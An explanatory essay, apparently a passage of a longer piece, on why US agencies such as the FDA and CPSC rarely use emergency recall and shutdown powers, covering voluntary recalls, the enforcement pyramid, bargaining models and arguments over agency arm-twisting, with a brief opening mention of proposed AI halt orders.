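# Rarely used emergency powers and voluntary safety action, from product recalls to AI halt orders

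## What emergency safety powers are and how rarely agencies use them

An emergency safety power is the legal authority to stop a product or activity that poses a serious danger before the ordinary procedure is complete. Several US agencies have one. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to recall food, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut down a reactor. Members of Congress have proposed a similar power to issue halt orders, which would suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model.

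Agencies seldom use these powers, although dangerous products often come off the market. The claims company Sedgwick counted roughly 3,295 recalls in 2025 across cars, consumer products, food, drugs and medical devices, according to Claims Journal (2026). Boyle, Fama and colleagues counted 523 recalls of FDA-regulated food alone, using the agency's data (*Recall Litigation and Regulatory Trends*, 2026). Congress gave the FDA power to order food recalls in January 2011. By April 2026 the agency had used it once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response* (2026). Nearly all other recalls were voluntary, meaning that the company carried them out without a binding order, often after an agency had asked it to.

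### From a request to a court order

An agency that finds a dangerous product can take several steps before it issues an order. The steps below are listed by legal force, but an agency may take them in a different order or take two at once.

The mildest tool is an informal request. An inspector or compliance officer tells the company what is wrong and asks for a fix, perhaps in a meeting or a warning letter. Agency staff decide whether to ask, and the request does not bind the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Food Recalls and Other FDA Administrative Enforcement Actions* calls FDA warning letters "informal and advisory", and courts generally agree. A federal appeals court in Washington held that such letters are not final agency action, meaning a completed, legally binding decision. US courts usually require one before they will review what an agency did, so a company usually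 can't sue over a warning letter.

An agency can decide alone to issue a public warning, which addresses a company's customers directly. The company still has no legal duty to act, though its sales may suffer. In October 2026 the FDA recommended that D&M Smoked Fish, a New York firm, recall its cold smoked sprats because the plant lacked controls against the bacterium that causes botulism. The firm declined, and the FDA told shops and restaurants not to sell the fish (Food Safety News, *FDA issues warning about cold smoked fish because of botulism risk*, 2026).

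Warnings of this kind have become common at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which covers household goods from cribs to lawn mowers. The Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home 2025* (2025) counted 38 warnings after refused recalls in 2023 and 63 in 2024. For 2025, the product-safety consultant Don Mays counted 422 CPSC recalls and estimated that there would have been 541 if every company named in a warning had cooperated. The difference is about 119 recalls, or more than one in five of the 541.

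In a voluntary recall, the company makes the decision, but agency staff negotiate the terms. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* describes this process at the CPSC. Staff investigate, make a preliminary finding on whether the product is a "substantial product hazard", and grade the hazard from Class A (likely to kill or gravely injure, or very likely to cause serious injury) down to Class C. They then work out a plan with the company, which may include a halt to sales, notices to buyers, and a repair, replacement or refund. A company that wants to act quickly can use the Fast Track program, which skips the preliminary finding and aims for an approved plan within 20 days.

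Once the CPSC announces a voluntary recall, federal law forbids anyone to sell the product, so the word "voluntary" slightly understates the effect. But agencies can have limited control over how a recall is carried out. In *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that FDA officials said they cannot make device manufacturers adopt their recommendations for carrying out certain recalls. A voluntary suspension, such as a reactor owner's agreement to stay shut during repairs, is roughly comparable to a voluntary recall.

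A consent order makes an agreement between an agency and a company legally binding. The two negotiate the terms, and then the agency issues them as an order or a judge enters them as a consent decree. The company chooses whether to sign, but after that a breach can bring penalties. In December 1987 the Justice Department sued the major distributors of all-terrain vehicles on the CPSC's behalf, and the distributors entered preliminary consent decrees the same day.

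An emergency order needs nobody's agreement. The FDA's food power shows how much procedure can still come with one, and FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Mandatory Food Recalls* (2018) lays out the sequence:

1. The FDA must find a reasonable probability that the food is adulterated, or that its label omits a major allergen, and that exposure to it will cause serious harm or death to people or animals.
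2. It must write to the company and offer it the chance to stop distribution and recall the food itself. This is an opportunity to cure, a period in which a company may fix the problem before the agency issues an order.
3. If the company refuses or misses the deadline, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the food and to tell others in the supply chain to stop too.
4. The company can ask for an informal hearing, which must take place within two days of that order.
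5. After this the FDA can order the recall itself. Only the commissioner, the head of the agency, has the authority to do so.

In a court action, the government asks a federal judge to order the goods seized or forbid their sale. A company that disobeys the court risks punishment for contempt. Before 2011, the FDA generally had no other way to force contaminated food off the market.

To use its emergency power under Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, the CPSC must persuade a federal district court that a product is "imminently hazardous", and the court then grants the relief, according to *A New Era in CPSC Enforcement* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The commission can also order a recall on its own authority, but it generally has to hold a hearing first, and the company can then challenge the order in court. The commission rarely opens these proceedings. One it opened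 in 2012 was its second in 11 years.

### Influence without orders

Everyone at the lower steps knows that the upper ones exist. The shadow effect is the influence a power has on what companies agree to do when the agency could use it but does not. A food company that recalls its spinach because its lawyers expect an order by Friday is responding to this effect. There is little or no shadow effect if the company recalls the spinach because its own tests found salmonella and it fears lawsuits, but the two recalls look the same from outside.

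A shadow effect depends on the company believing that the agency would carry out its threat if talks failed. Legal authority alone does not guarantee that belief, because the company may think that the agency lacks the evidence or the staff, or that its head will never sign the order. When the FDA first invoked its food recall power in a letter to a company, the law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) concluded that the agency would use the threat of an order to get its way. The firm added that a single case was not enough to judge whether the agency would issue one.

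Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because officials rely on companies for technical information, deal with the same people for years and may hope to work for them later. An order that would anger those people can come to seem unreasonable. A captured agency would issue few orders and announce many agreements, but so would an agency whose threat to issue orders was very effective. This makes it hard to rule out capture by counting orders and agreements.

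### How often agencies use each power

The table compares the known uses of six powers with what companies do by agreement. The entries for reactors, pesticides and mines give the scale of use and landmark cases, not official totals.

| Power | Who decides | Known use | Action by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA food recall order (since 2011) | FDA commissioner | 1 order, in 2018 | 523 food recalls in 2025 |
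| FDA medical device recall order (since 1990) | FDA | 4 recalls, none since 1992 | 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020–2024, all voluntary |
| CPSC imminent-hazard suit (since 1972) | Federal court, at the government's request | At least 5 attempts, the latest in July 2026 | 422 recalls in 2025 |
| NRC immediately effective shutdown order | NRC | Rare; the best-known case is Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, in 1987 | Owners shut reactors themselves when license conditions require it |
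| Emergency pesticide suspension | Environmental Protection Agency | A few since 1979, including the weedkiller DCPA in 2024 | Manufacturers regularly ask the agency to cancel registrations |
| Mine withdrawal order | A federal inspector, on the spot | Routine, with many every year | The operator must clear the area first and fix the danger afterwards |

Counts of voluntary recalls vary a little by source. For 2025, Sedgwick counted 517 FDA food recalls and 414 consumer product recalls. The CPSC's figure is higher, at 542, but it combines recalls and warnings, so it includes companies that refused to recall (CPSC, 2026). These differences don't much change the comparison with mandatory recalls. FDA's latest available report to Congress, the *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* for fiscal year 2024, lists no activity under the food power, not even a letter.

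The CPSC is known to have tried to use its imminent-hazard power in court five times, though no settled total exists. CPSC officials once told GAO that the agency had tried only once, in 1986, over lawn darts, and had failed. The Congressional Research Service found court records of three other cases: two from 1977, over baseball pitching machines and a fairground ride, and the 1987 case against the all-terrain vehicle distributors. CPSC (2026) announced the fifth, over immersion water heaters, in July 2026. As of 2018, no court appeared ever to have declared a product imminently hazardous. The agency may rarely use the power partly because it has to prove more under Section 12 than in an ordinary hazard case and wins much the same relief.

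Mines are the exception in the table, mostly because of how the power is designed. A mine inspector who sees an imminent danger, such as a bad roof, immediately orders everyone out of the affected area, without needing a letter to the company or a signature from the head of the agency. The order may cover one tunnel for one afternoon. So emergency orders are rare where they are expensive, slow to prepare and aimed at a whole product or plant.

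### One FDA order or three?

Sources differ on how often the FDA has used its power to order food recalls. Food Safety News' *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory* lists three uses, in 2013, 2014 and 2018, while the Congressional Research Service lists one, in 2018.

The confusion seems to start with the FDA's own reports. In February 2013 the agency wrote to Kasel Associates, a Denver maker of pet treats, offering it the chance to recall voluntarily. The FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* for that period lists the letter as an enforcement action under the new power. In November 2013 the FDA sent the same kind of letter to USPlabs, a Dallas company whose diet supplements it had linked to a cluster of liver disease. The next report (2015) calls this the "second time" the FDA had used its authority "by sending such a letter". The USPlabs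 letter was sent in the government's fiscal year 2014, which probably explains the "2014" in the longer list.

Neither letter was an order, but USPlabs began its recall three days after the date on its letter, and Kasel eventually recalled too. Triangle Pharmanaturals did not recall its products after the FDA wrote to it. The company sold kratom, a plant product that the law treats as a dietary supplement, and several of its products had tested positive for salmonella. In April 2018, the FDA issued what its *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report to Congress* describes as its first mandatory recall order. *FDA issues final guidance on mandatory recall authority*, in the trade paper The Packer, also counts one order, plus two cases in which the FDA began the process and the companies then chose to recall.

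By late 2018, the FDA had therefore formally started the process three times but issued only one order. Counting all three as orders would wrongly suggest that three companies held out until the FDA ordered them to act, when two of them gave in after receiving the letter.

### What a low count can mean

The FDA's count of recall orders was bound to be low because the law allows an order only after a company has had the chance to recall voluntarily and has not done so. When a company recalls at the letter stage, the agency has no need to issue an order. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb interpreted the low count favorably, saying that the agency had not been shy about its recall powers and that most companies cooperate quickly. On this view, orders are rare because the threat of one is enough to make companies recall.

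But companies have plenty of other reasons to recall. GAO found that the manufacturer itself had identified the problem in 3,788 of the 3,934 device recalls it examined, or 96 percent. The FDA identified it in another 145, and made a formal request for a recall in exactly one case. Some of those manufacturers may have acted early because they knew an order was possible, but the numbers can't separate them from companies that feared a lawsuit or just didn't want to hurt patients. Meat and poultry make the point more sharply. The Department of Agriculture has no power to order a recall of either, as Food Safety News notes, and yet it oversaw 42 recalls in 2025. (The department does have inspectors in the plants, which gives it leverage of another kind.)

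A less favorable explanation for the rarity of orders is that agencies are reluctant to issue them, and the smoked fish case is consistent with this. When a company refused to recall its fish over a botulism risk, the FDA responded that day with a press notice rather than an order. It may have had a sound legal reason, since its inspectors had found missing controls but the agency did not report finding toxin in the fish. Or it may have been reluctant to use a power it had used once in fifteen years. The number of orders alone can't show which explanation is right, because it would be low whether companies recalled products early for fear of an order or the agency had become unwilling to issue one.

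## Two explanations of why a safety power goes unused

There are two explanations for why agencies seldom use their emergency powers. On the threat view, companies give in because they expect an order if they refuse, so the agency rarely needs to issue one. On the idle-power view, the agency probably wouldn't issue an order anyway, and companies withdraw dangerous products because they fear lawsuits, lost sales and bad publicity. Both can be true, in different agencies or in different cases at the same agency. If the threat view is closer to the truth, Congress can improve safety a lot by creating a power that agencies almost never use, whereas on the idle-power view another such power will change little.

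### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the best-known version of the threat view. It describes an agency's tools as a pyramid. Persuasion, the tool used most often, is at the base, followed by warning letters, fines, criminal prosecution, temporary shutdown of a plant and, at the top, permanent loss of the company's license. The agency starts at the bottom, moves up when a company resists and moves back down when it cooperates, a strategy game theorists call tit-for-tat.

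Starting gently saves money, because inspectors who prosecute first spend their time in court instead of in mines. It also keeps the goodwill of managers who would have complied anyway. Braithwaite, who had done fieldwork on mines and nursing homes, saw that friendly inspectors also learned more. Mine safety directors would take them aside and point out hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix.

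But this gentle approach depends on a severe final sanction. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the tougher that sanction is, the more companies settle at the base of the pyramid and the less often the agency has to escalate. On this account, rare use of a power is a sign that it works. They cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on experience at the US price-control office during the Second World War, that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if they believed the agency would carry out its threat to punish the evaders. These figures are one official's impressions, but they explain how a few punishments could influence a whole industry.

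The book also draws on a study of 96 Australian regulators, which Braithwaite and colleagues sorted by how they enforced the law. The agencies in one cluster had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over other banks, for example, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns". The pattern fits the threat view but doesn't support it strongly. They acknowledge that the data could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals, and a captured agency with large powers would have been in the same cluster.

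Their argument also requires the agency to have usable sanctions of every size, which matters for emergency powers. If a regulator can take a television station off the air but can do little else, officials will find that penalty politically impossible for all but the worst offenses. The station's owners know this, so the threat may do little to deter lesser offenses. Many emergency orders have this problem because they stop a whole product or plant. A mine inspector, by contrast, can close one tunnel for an afternoon, which a mine operator can easily believe will happen.

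Ayres and Braithwaite advise agencies to leave the threat unspoken in most dealings. They believe people tend to act responsibly when they feel trusted and resist when they feel accused. If they're right, the most effective threats may leave little trace in letters or minutes, so an outsider will struggle to find out whether a threat prompted a given recall.

### Cooperation at the FDA

Scott Gottlieb's remark that most companies cooperate resembles the threat view, but he did not claim, as that view does, that companies move quickly because the FDA could force them to. In December 2017 Gottlieb, then FDA commissioner, wrote in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D.* that a food recall happens, on average, within four days of the problem's discovery, and that the FDA can mandate certain recalls when a company does not cooperate.

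Gottlieb, who defended the low count, sounded less content with it in November 2018. In a statement that the trade outlet Food Manufacturing published as *FDA Commissioner Issues Statement*, the commissioner said that some companies had not agreed to recall food even when it was reasonably likely to cause serious illness or death. Gottlieb called this unacceptable and wanted the FDA to use its recall power in more cases. Some of those companies may have agreed to a recall once they got a formal letter.

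The FDA can also suspend a food facility's registration, which stops the facility from distributing any food. Gottlieb mentioned that a new team of senior FDA officials had started or sped up the suspension process for two facilities. A company that thinks a recall order is unlikely might still take a recall request seriously because of this power.

### Threats in new industries

An agency may also prefer threats because it doesn't yet know enough to issue a binding rule or order. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defends their use in industries that are changing fast, where the facts are unclear. Wu counts warning letters, official speeches and private meetings as threats if they warn of possible agency action. Without threats, Wu argues, an agency facing a new technology must either make law or ignore the area. A rule based on poor facts may last for years, and court challenges can leave everyone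 uncertain in the meantime. Ignoring the area means giving up public oversight while the industry takes shape. Wu finds threats much harder to justify in a settled industry, where the facts are clearer.

One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet networks. Powell told the industry to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including people's right to reach the applications they choose. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. The company signed a consent decree and paid $15,000, although the FCC had made no rule on the subject.

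Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replies that Wu's choice between making law and doing nothing is a false dilemma. An agency that lacks facts can gather them through a public inquiry, a staff investigation or a workshop. It can start writing a rule and drop it later, and US law also allows emergency rules. Indeed, the FCC opened an inquiry into Powell's principles three years after the speech, and Brito asks why it could not have done so earlier. (Brito also objects that threats avoid the checks of formal procedure, which is a separate question from whether they work.)

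Brito is right that agencies have more options than Wu allows. But a product can stay on sale during an inquiry, so the agency still has to decide what to do about a possible danger before the inquiry ends. A threat is most useful then, but an emergency order usually requires evidence of serious danger. The uncertainty that makes a threat attractive to the agency also gives the company reason to doubt that an order would hold up. Wu avoids this problem by assuming that the threats are unenforceable, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite rely on a sanction that the agency could impose.

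### A simple bargaining model

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modeled this kind of bargaining between a regulator and a polluter. The two negotiate over how much pollution to cut, knowing that legislation may follow if they fail to agree. They showed that with a single company there is always a deal that benefits both sides, and that the company generally agrees to cut more when legislation is more likely.

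The same logic applies to recalls and shutdowns. Suppose an agency asks a company to take a voluntary step, such as a recall, and will seek an order if the company refuses. Let *p* be the chance that the agency issues an order and the order survives any court challenge, and let *L* be the company's loss under it. Refusing also has costs that don't depend on the order, such as lawsuits, lost sales and bad publicity. Call these *A*. On average, then, refusing costs the company *pL* + *A*, so it will accept the voluntary step if:

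cost of the step ≤ *pL* + *A*

The agency compares the step with what it could expect from a fight. Let *B* be the safety benefit of the order, and *K* the cost of seeking it, including staff time and political trouble. The agency will accept the step if:

safety benefit of the step ≥ *pB* − *K*

In an example with invented numbers, an order would cost the company $100 million, the chance of one is 30 percent, and the other costs of refusing are $5 million. The company will spend up to $35 million (0.3 × 100 + 5) on a voluntary step. The agency values the full safety benefit of the order at 100 points and the burden of seeking it at 10. It expects 20 points (0.3 × 100 − 10) from seeking the order, so it will accept a voluntary step worth as little as 20. The two sides make a deal and the agency never issues an order, but the public may get only a fifth of the safety that the order would have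 brought.

The public could also do better than that. If each point of safety costs the company $1 million, the company will accept up to 35 points, and the deal will fall somewhere between 20 and 35. There is room for a deal because of this gap of 15, which is *A* + *K*, the total the two sides save by not fighting.

*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) gives another reason, the certainty of a deal. It assumes, realistically, that each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. A certain, moderate step then costs the company less than a gamble between a full order and nothing, and the regulator prefers certainty too. The company's $35 million could also buy more safety. If the first 59 points cost $35 million and the last 41 cost $65 million, for instance, the company might agree to up to 59. An agency that issues no orders could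 therefore be getting 59 percent of the possible safety or only 20 percent.

The next table changes the chance of an order and keeps the other numbers the same.

| Chance of an order | Most the company will spend | Least the agency will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $55 million | 40 points |
| 30% | $35 million | 20 points |
| 15% | $20 million | 5 points |
| 10% | $15 million | 0 points |
| Under 10%, if the company knows the agency won't try | $5 million | Anything |

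In the last row, the most the company will spend drops suddenly from about $15 million to $5 million, the amount it would spend if the power did not exist. When *p* is below 10 percent, the agency would put 10 points' worth of effort into a fight that it expects to yield fewer than 10, so *pB* is less than *K* and the agency does better not to fight. A company that can work this out has no reason to fear an order. The agency will take whatever the company offers, since any voluntary step is better than nothing. It can still announce a voluntary recall, and the announcement may look just like one that followed a strong threat.

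A weak threat can be enough if the agency asks for very little. Brito notes that courts later repeatedly found that the FCC had no authority to issue the kind of internet rules that Powell's principles implied. But Madison River paid only $15,000, and avoiding even a 1 percent chance of losing $1.5 million is worth that much.

The model treats the chance of an order as fixed, as does Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator can raise that chance by working harder to get a law passed, and the company can act before talks begin. If the company cuts some pollution early, the regulator has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one passed, which weakens the threat. In their model, this early action makes society worse off if a negotiated agreement follows, but better off if the regulator can only use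 mandatory rules. A company might similarly use a quick but narrow recall to make a broad order seem not worth the effort.

Segerson and Miceli found that when a threat applies to a whole industry, each company may hold back, hoping the others will do enough, and this can make an agreement less likely. A recall order mostly avoids this problem because it applies to one company.

The model also shows why the two views are hard to tell apart. A company facing a 30 percent chance of an order that would cost it $100 million, plus $5 million in other costs, will spend up to $35 million on a recall. A company that faces no chance of an order but expects to lose $35 million from lawsuits and lost sales will spend up to the same amount. The two companies would carry out the same recall, and the agency would not issue an order in either case.

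### Why the power may be idle

On the idle-power view, the chance of an order is close to zero, and companies act voluntarily almost entirely because of the other costs of refusing. One reason the chance is so low is that orders are slow. Potomac Law, a law firm that advises companies on product safety, describes an ordinary administrative order from the CPSC as "a years-long process". Delay makes an order less useful to the agency and less of a threat to the company. Suppose that customers have already eaten 60 percent of a contaminated food by the time an order takes effect. The order can now bring at most 40 points of safety, and it might cost the company $40 million instead of $100 million. With a 30 percent chance of an order, the company will spend only $17 million, down from $35 million. The agency expects to gain only 2 points from a fight, down from 20, so it is close to giving up.

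Orders are also risky for the officials who issue them. Everyone knows who issued a mistaken order, especially at the FDA, where only the commissioner can order a food recall, but people never find out that an order kept them from falling ill. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that an agency with large powers and little willingness to use them is vulnerable to losing in court the first time it tries. Officials who worry about this have a reason to put off the first attempt, which leaves the power untested in court.

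Companies have other reasons to act, and some of the best evidence for this is in *Responsive Regulation* itself. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives at large corporations that had been through public scandals. Serious financial damage was not widespread, but the executives cared deeply about their own reputations and their company's. Braithwaite also describes a drug company that kept fairly high standards in a poor country with effectively no drug regulation. In places where the authorities never prosecuted nursing homes, for-profit homes often agreed to costly changes that an inspector requested. Some managers said they did so because it was the law, while others agreed with the inspector that the change would be good for residents.

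The nursing homes come close to a direct test because managers paid for changes even though they knew that refusing carried almost no legal risk. But these are fieldwork observations and don't show how common such behavior is. Ayres and Braithwaite add that companies that talked about social responsibility quite often didn't act on it. Nursing home managers also have daily contact with the people they might harm, unlike an online seller of cheap chargers, which may care less about its reputation.

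Refusing to act can also bring penalties under other laws. Food Safety News questions how voluntary a food recall is when a company that fails to act could face criminal charges. A company might recall its food for fear of prosecution, without considering the possibility of a recall order. The recall power would then go unused even though the law had largely prompted the recall.

### When an unused threat stops being believed

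Supporters of the idle-power view often add that a threat becomes less credible if nobody ever carries it out. This is plausible, but companies learn that an agency is bluffing only when one of them refuses and gets away with it. If every company gives in, no one tests the threat, and a long record without orders is no evidence of what would happen to a company that refused.

A small calculation shows how quickly belief could fade. Suppose companies think an agency is equally likely to be serious or bluffing. A serious agency would impose an order after 60 percent of refusals and a bluffing agency never would, so the chance of an order starts at 30 percent. The other numbers are the same as before. Then companies start to refuse, and no order follows:

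| Refusals without an order | Chance that the agency is serious | Chance of an order next time | Most the next company will spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | $35 million |
| 1 | 29% | 17% | $22 million |
| 2 | 14% | 8% | $13 million |
| 3 | 6% | 4% | $9 million |

A single order would have the opposite effect. A bluffing agency never issues one, so companies would know that the agency was serious. The chance of an order would rise to 60 percent, and the next company would spend up to $65 million. This gives an agency a reason to fight a case that isn't worth the trouble on its own, because the order could improve its bargaining position with many other companies. Ayres and Braithwaite similarly suggest that one famous victory over a powerful corporation could help an agency for a long time. Real companies would be less certain, since a new agency head may be more or less willing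 to issue orders than the last.

The number of refusals is a better guide than the number of orders to whether a threat is losing its effect. At the CPSC, public warnings after refused recalls roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025, if Mays's estimate is right. If other companies noticed that most of these refusals led only to a warning, they probably became less afraid of an order. But some refusals may have another cause. Potomac Law notes that the CPSC has issued more warnings about unsafe imports. Foreign sellers may have few US assets to lose, so they could ignore the threat of an order even if they fully believed it.

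Agencies can look more dangerous than they are. Ayres and Braithwaite describe Keith Hawkins's 1984 study of British water pollution inspectors, who could expect only tiny fines if they prosecuted. The inspectors played up the humiliation and bad publicity of a court appearance, and made it seem inevitable that enforcement would get tougher if a company held out. This approach helped them keep their authority, but Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that it would last long in the US, where companies are quicker to go to court. The approach also relied on shame and publicity, so it is only partly evidence that legal threats work.

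An agency can also weaken its own threat. In 1987 the chairman of Australia's broadcasting tribunal said that gaps in the law had made it "a toothless tiger", and newspapers repeated the phrase. The tribunal still had strong powers in other areas. Ayres and Braithwaite wondered whether broadcasters stopped taking those powers seriously too, but had no data to tell.

### What each view predicts

The two views predict different things when an agency's powers change, or when a company tests them.

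| Event | If companies already feared an order | If the power was idle |
|---|---|---|
| Congress gives an agency a new power | Reluctant companies recall sooner and more fully | Little changes |
| An agency lacks a power that similar agencies have | More companies refuse or delay, and those that agree do less | Companies behave much as they do elsewhere |
| An agency uses a power for the first time in years | Little changes, because companies already expected it | Companies give in faster if they expect more orders, and otherwise carry on as before |
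| A company refuses and no order follows | More companies refuse | Little changes |

The total number of recalls may be a poor test of these predictions. In the first example above, the threat of an order changes what a company does only if its recall costs between $5 million and $35 million. Below that range, the company will carry out the recall even if the agency has no power to order one, and above it, the company will refuse even if the agency does have that power. A new power could therefore matter a great deal in a few dangerous cases and hardly affect the total. It makes more sense to look at companies that were reluctant to act, and at how quickly and thoroughly they carried out their recalls.

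Even an effective threat should not eliminate orders forever. A company with $2 million in assets can't lose $100 million, and some owners are too stubborn to respond to any threat. Ayres and Braithwaite heard from regulators about nursing home owners who resented official demands so much that they let the government close them. An agency has to stop such companies by force. If it knows of companies like these and still issues no orders for many years, the more likely explanation is that it is reluctant or unable to act.

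If an agency issued its first order in decades and other companies immediately became more cooperative, this would show that the power can influence companies when they believe the agency will use it. But it would also suggest that they hadn't much feared the power before, which counts against the claim that the unused power had been influencing them all along. Potomac Law says that the CPSC's return to imminent-hazard suits, after nearly 40 years, changes recall negotiations "significantly". The firm offers no figures, and it sells advice to companies worried about such suits. If the firm is right, the power probably influenced companies much less during those 40 years than it could have.

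It is also hard to test the effect of a new power because Congress may add it after a scandal, when companies are also more afraid of lawsuits and bad publicity. Recalls could then speed up after the new law even if no company considered the power. A good test would compare, over the same period, companies that the new power covers with similar companies that it does not.

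## The objection that private bargaining escapes courts and the public

A third group of critics accepts that threats often work but objects to how they work. When an agency asks for a recall and the company agrees, no judge examines the evidence, and the public may learn little about what either side wanted. Some fear that the agency will get more from the company than the law allows, because the company is afraid to refuse, while others fear that it will ask for too little, because its officials have grown close to the company.

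The bargaining model can represent both fears. In the earlier example, the company would spend up to $35 million on a voluntary step, and the agency would accept as little as 20 points of safety out of 100. Suppose the company also expects an angry agency to delay its next product application, at a cost of $30 million. It will now spend up to $65 million, although the law and the evidence have not changed. Suppose too that the officials hope to work for the company one day, and so count a fight as a burden of 25 points instead of 10. They will accept a step worth 5 points. If each point of safety costs $1 million, the deal could fall anywhere between 5 and 65 points, and the agency would announce a voluntary recall in every case.

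### Arm-twisting at the FDA

The fear that agencies take too much gets a full treatment from Noah (2008), in *The Little Agency That Could*. Noah, a law professor, uses the term "arm-twisting" for the FDA's habit of threatening a penalty, or hinting that it will withhold a benefit, to get something it could not simply order. The argument goes like this:

1. The FDA asks a company to do something voluntarily. The request binds nobody.
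2. Because it binds nobody, it is not final agency action, so courts will generally refuse to review it.
3. The company could refuse and wait for the FDA to sue. But it will need the agency's goodwill for years, and it fears bad publicity or retaliation, so it agrees.
4. Once it has agreed, it has lost its chance to challenge the legal basis for the request.

Noah accepts that such threats are often just an easier way of doing what Congress authorized. But the four steps work equally well when the law does not support the FDA.

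Recalls were a good example in 2008, when the FDA could order them for only a few kinds of product, such as medical devices and infant formula. Companies recalled other products because they expected the agency to go to court or to the press otherwise. The FDA generally resisted proposals for an explicit recall power. According to a 1984 account that Noah quotes, officials feared Congress would attach slow and burdensome procedures to it, and requests backed by an implicit threat were already working. In the example above, an agency with no power to issue an order could still get the company to spend $35 million, because refusing would bring $5 million in ordinary costs and the company feared another $30 million in retaliation.

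Some of the FDA's bargains went beyond recalls. In 1991 the drug company Syntex signed a consent decree that required it to run corrective advertisements and, for two years, to show the FDA all its promotional material in advance. The law generally forbids the FDA to demand such advance review. A trade publication reported that the agency had threatened to seize all the company's stock of Naprosyn, a painkiller.

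Five years later, the FDA approved the fat substitute olestra days before Procter & Gamble's patents on it were due to expire. The company, which had spent more than $200 million on the product, promised further safety studies. The FDA announced it would treat the approval as void from the beginning if the company didn't carry them out. In doing so, the agency seemingly ignored the procedure Congress had set for withdrawing an approval.

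Many people would think those studies a good idea. Congress later gave the FDA wider power to require research on drugs after approval, which the agency had long been getting through bargaining. So an agency that exceeds its powers may sometimes be acting ahead of the law rather than against its purpose. In *Governance by the Backdoor* (2014), Noah replies that even when the FDA asks only for what it could have ordered, the company gives up the procedural safeguards of a formal order.

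### Are companies really afraid of retaliation?

Noah's argument depends on the third step. There is plenty of evidence for that step, but most of it is what people in the industry say. Forbes reported in 1993 that 84 percent of respondents to a survey had not pressed potentially legitimate complaints against the FDA because they feared retaliation. At congressional hearings two years later, Republican members accused the agency of punishing its critics. John Dingell, a senior Democrat, replied that a fuller review of the five cases they had chosen showed that the accusations were premature.

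Companies behave as if suing their regulators were a bad idea. Parrillo (2025), in *Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy*, searched court dockets for lawsuits by companies against the agencies that regulate their safety. Between 2008 and 2023, the FDA sent at least 123 letters rejecting new drugs, and no company brought a serious court challenge to any of them, though developing a drug costs well over $1 billion on average. Companies had sued so rarely that the federal appeals court in Washington did not decide until 2022 whether such a letter is final agency action, when it held that a letter rejecting a generic drug is not. The former general counsel of a large drug manufacturer told Parrillo that companies feared reprisals from the FDA, but "overly so".

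Fear of the agency can't be the whole explanation, because coal companies also deal with their regulator constantly but often sue it. Parrillo points out that mine inspectors protect workers, whereas the FDA protects the drug companies' own customers, who might stop buying from a manufacturer they saw fighting a safety agency. Drugmakers also profit from the public's trust in FDA approval. A company may therefore avoid suing because a lawsuit would hurt its business, even if it expects no retaliation from the agency.

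### When a court will hear the case

Courts have mostly confirmed the second step of Noah's argument. *Holistic Candlers v. FDA* (2012) concerned ear candles, hollow waxed tubes that people place in one ear and light at the far end. The FDA had sent several manufacturers letters warning that these were unapproved medical devices and that it might seize them or go to court. The manufacturers sued and lost. The appeals court in Washington held that the letters had no legal consequences of their own and did not complete the FDA's decision-making.

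The same court had already applied this reasoning to a recall request in *Reliable Automatic Sprinkler v. CPSC* (2003). CPSC staff had told a manufacturer that they intended to make a preliminary finding that its sprinkler heads were a substantial product hazard, and had asked it to take corrective action. The company argued that the CPSC had no authority over the sprinkler heads because they were not consumer products. The judges would not decide that question until the commission had finished a formal case. A company asked to hold back a product is usually in the same position, and can get a ruling only by refusing and waiting.

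A formal order, by contrast, can be challenged in court. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), an Idaho couple had put dirt and rock on their lot to prepare for building a house. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declared that the lot contained protected wetlands, ordered them to restore it and refused them a hearing. By the government's account, they risked penalties of up to $75,000 for each day they disobeyed. All nine Supreme Court justices held that the order was final agency action and that the couple could sue immediately. The Court saw no sign that Congress had meant to allow the "strong-arming" of people into "voluntary compliance" without judicial review.

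After *Sackett*, a company could probably go to court immediately to challenge a binding order to stop selling a product, unless Congress had postponed or barred review. It would still have to persuade a judge to suspend the order while the case went on. But the decision doesn't help a company that has received only a request, and it gives an agency that wants to stay out of court a reason to make requests instead of issuing orders.

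Noah found one case in which a court agreed to review an FDA warning letter. In such letters, the FDA used to tell drug and device companies that it had advised government buyers to stop dealing with them. Den-Mat, a maker of dental products, sued. In 1992 a federal court in Maryland held that the purchasing freeze made the dispute reviewable, since it amounted to seizing everything the company would have sold to federal agencies. By the same logic, a company might be able to challenge an agency's request in court if the agency combined it with an immediate penalty. One trial court's decision is weak support for that, however, and the FDA later dropped the statement about government buyers from its letters.

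### Informal pressure on speech

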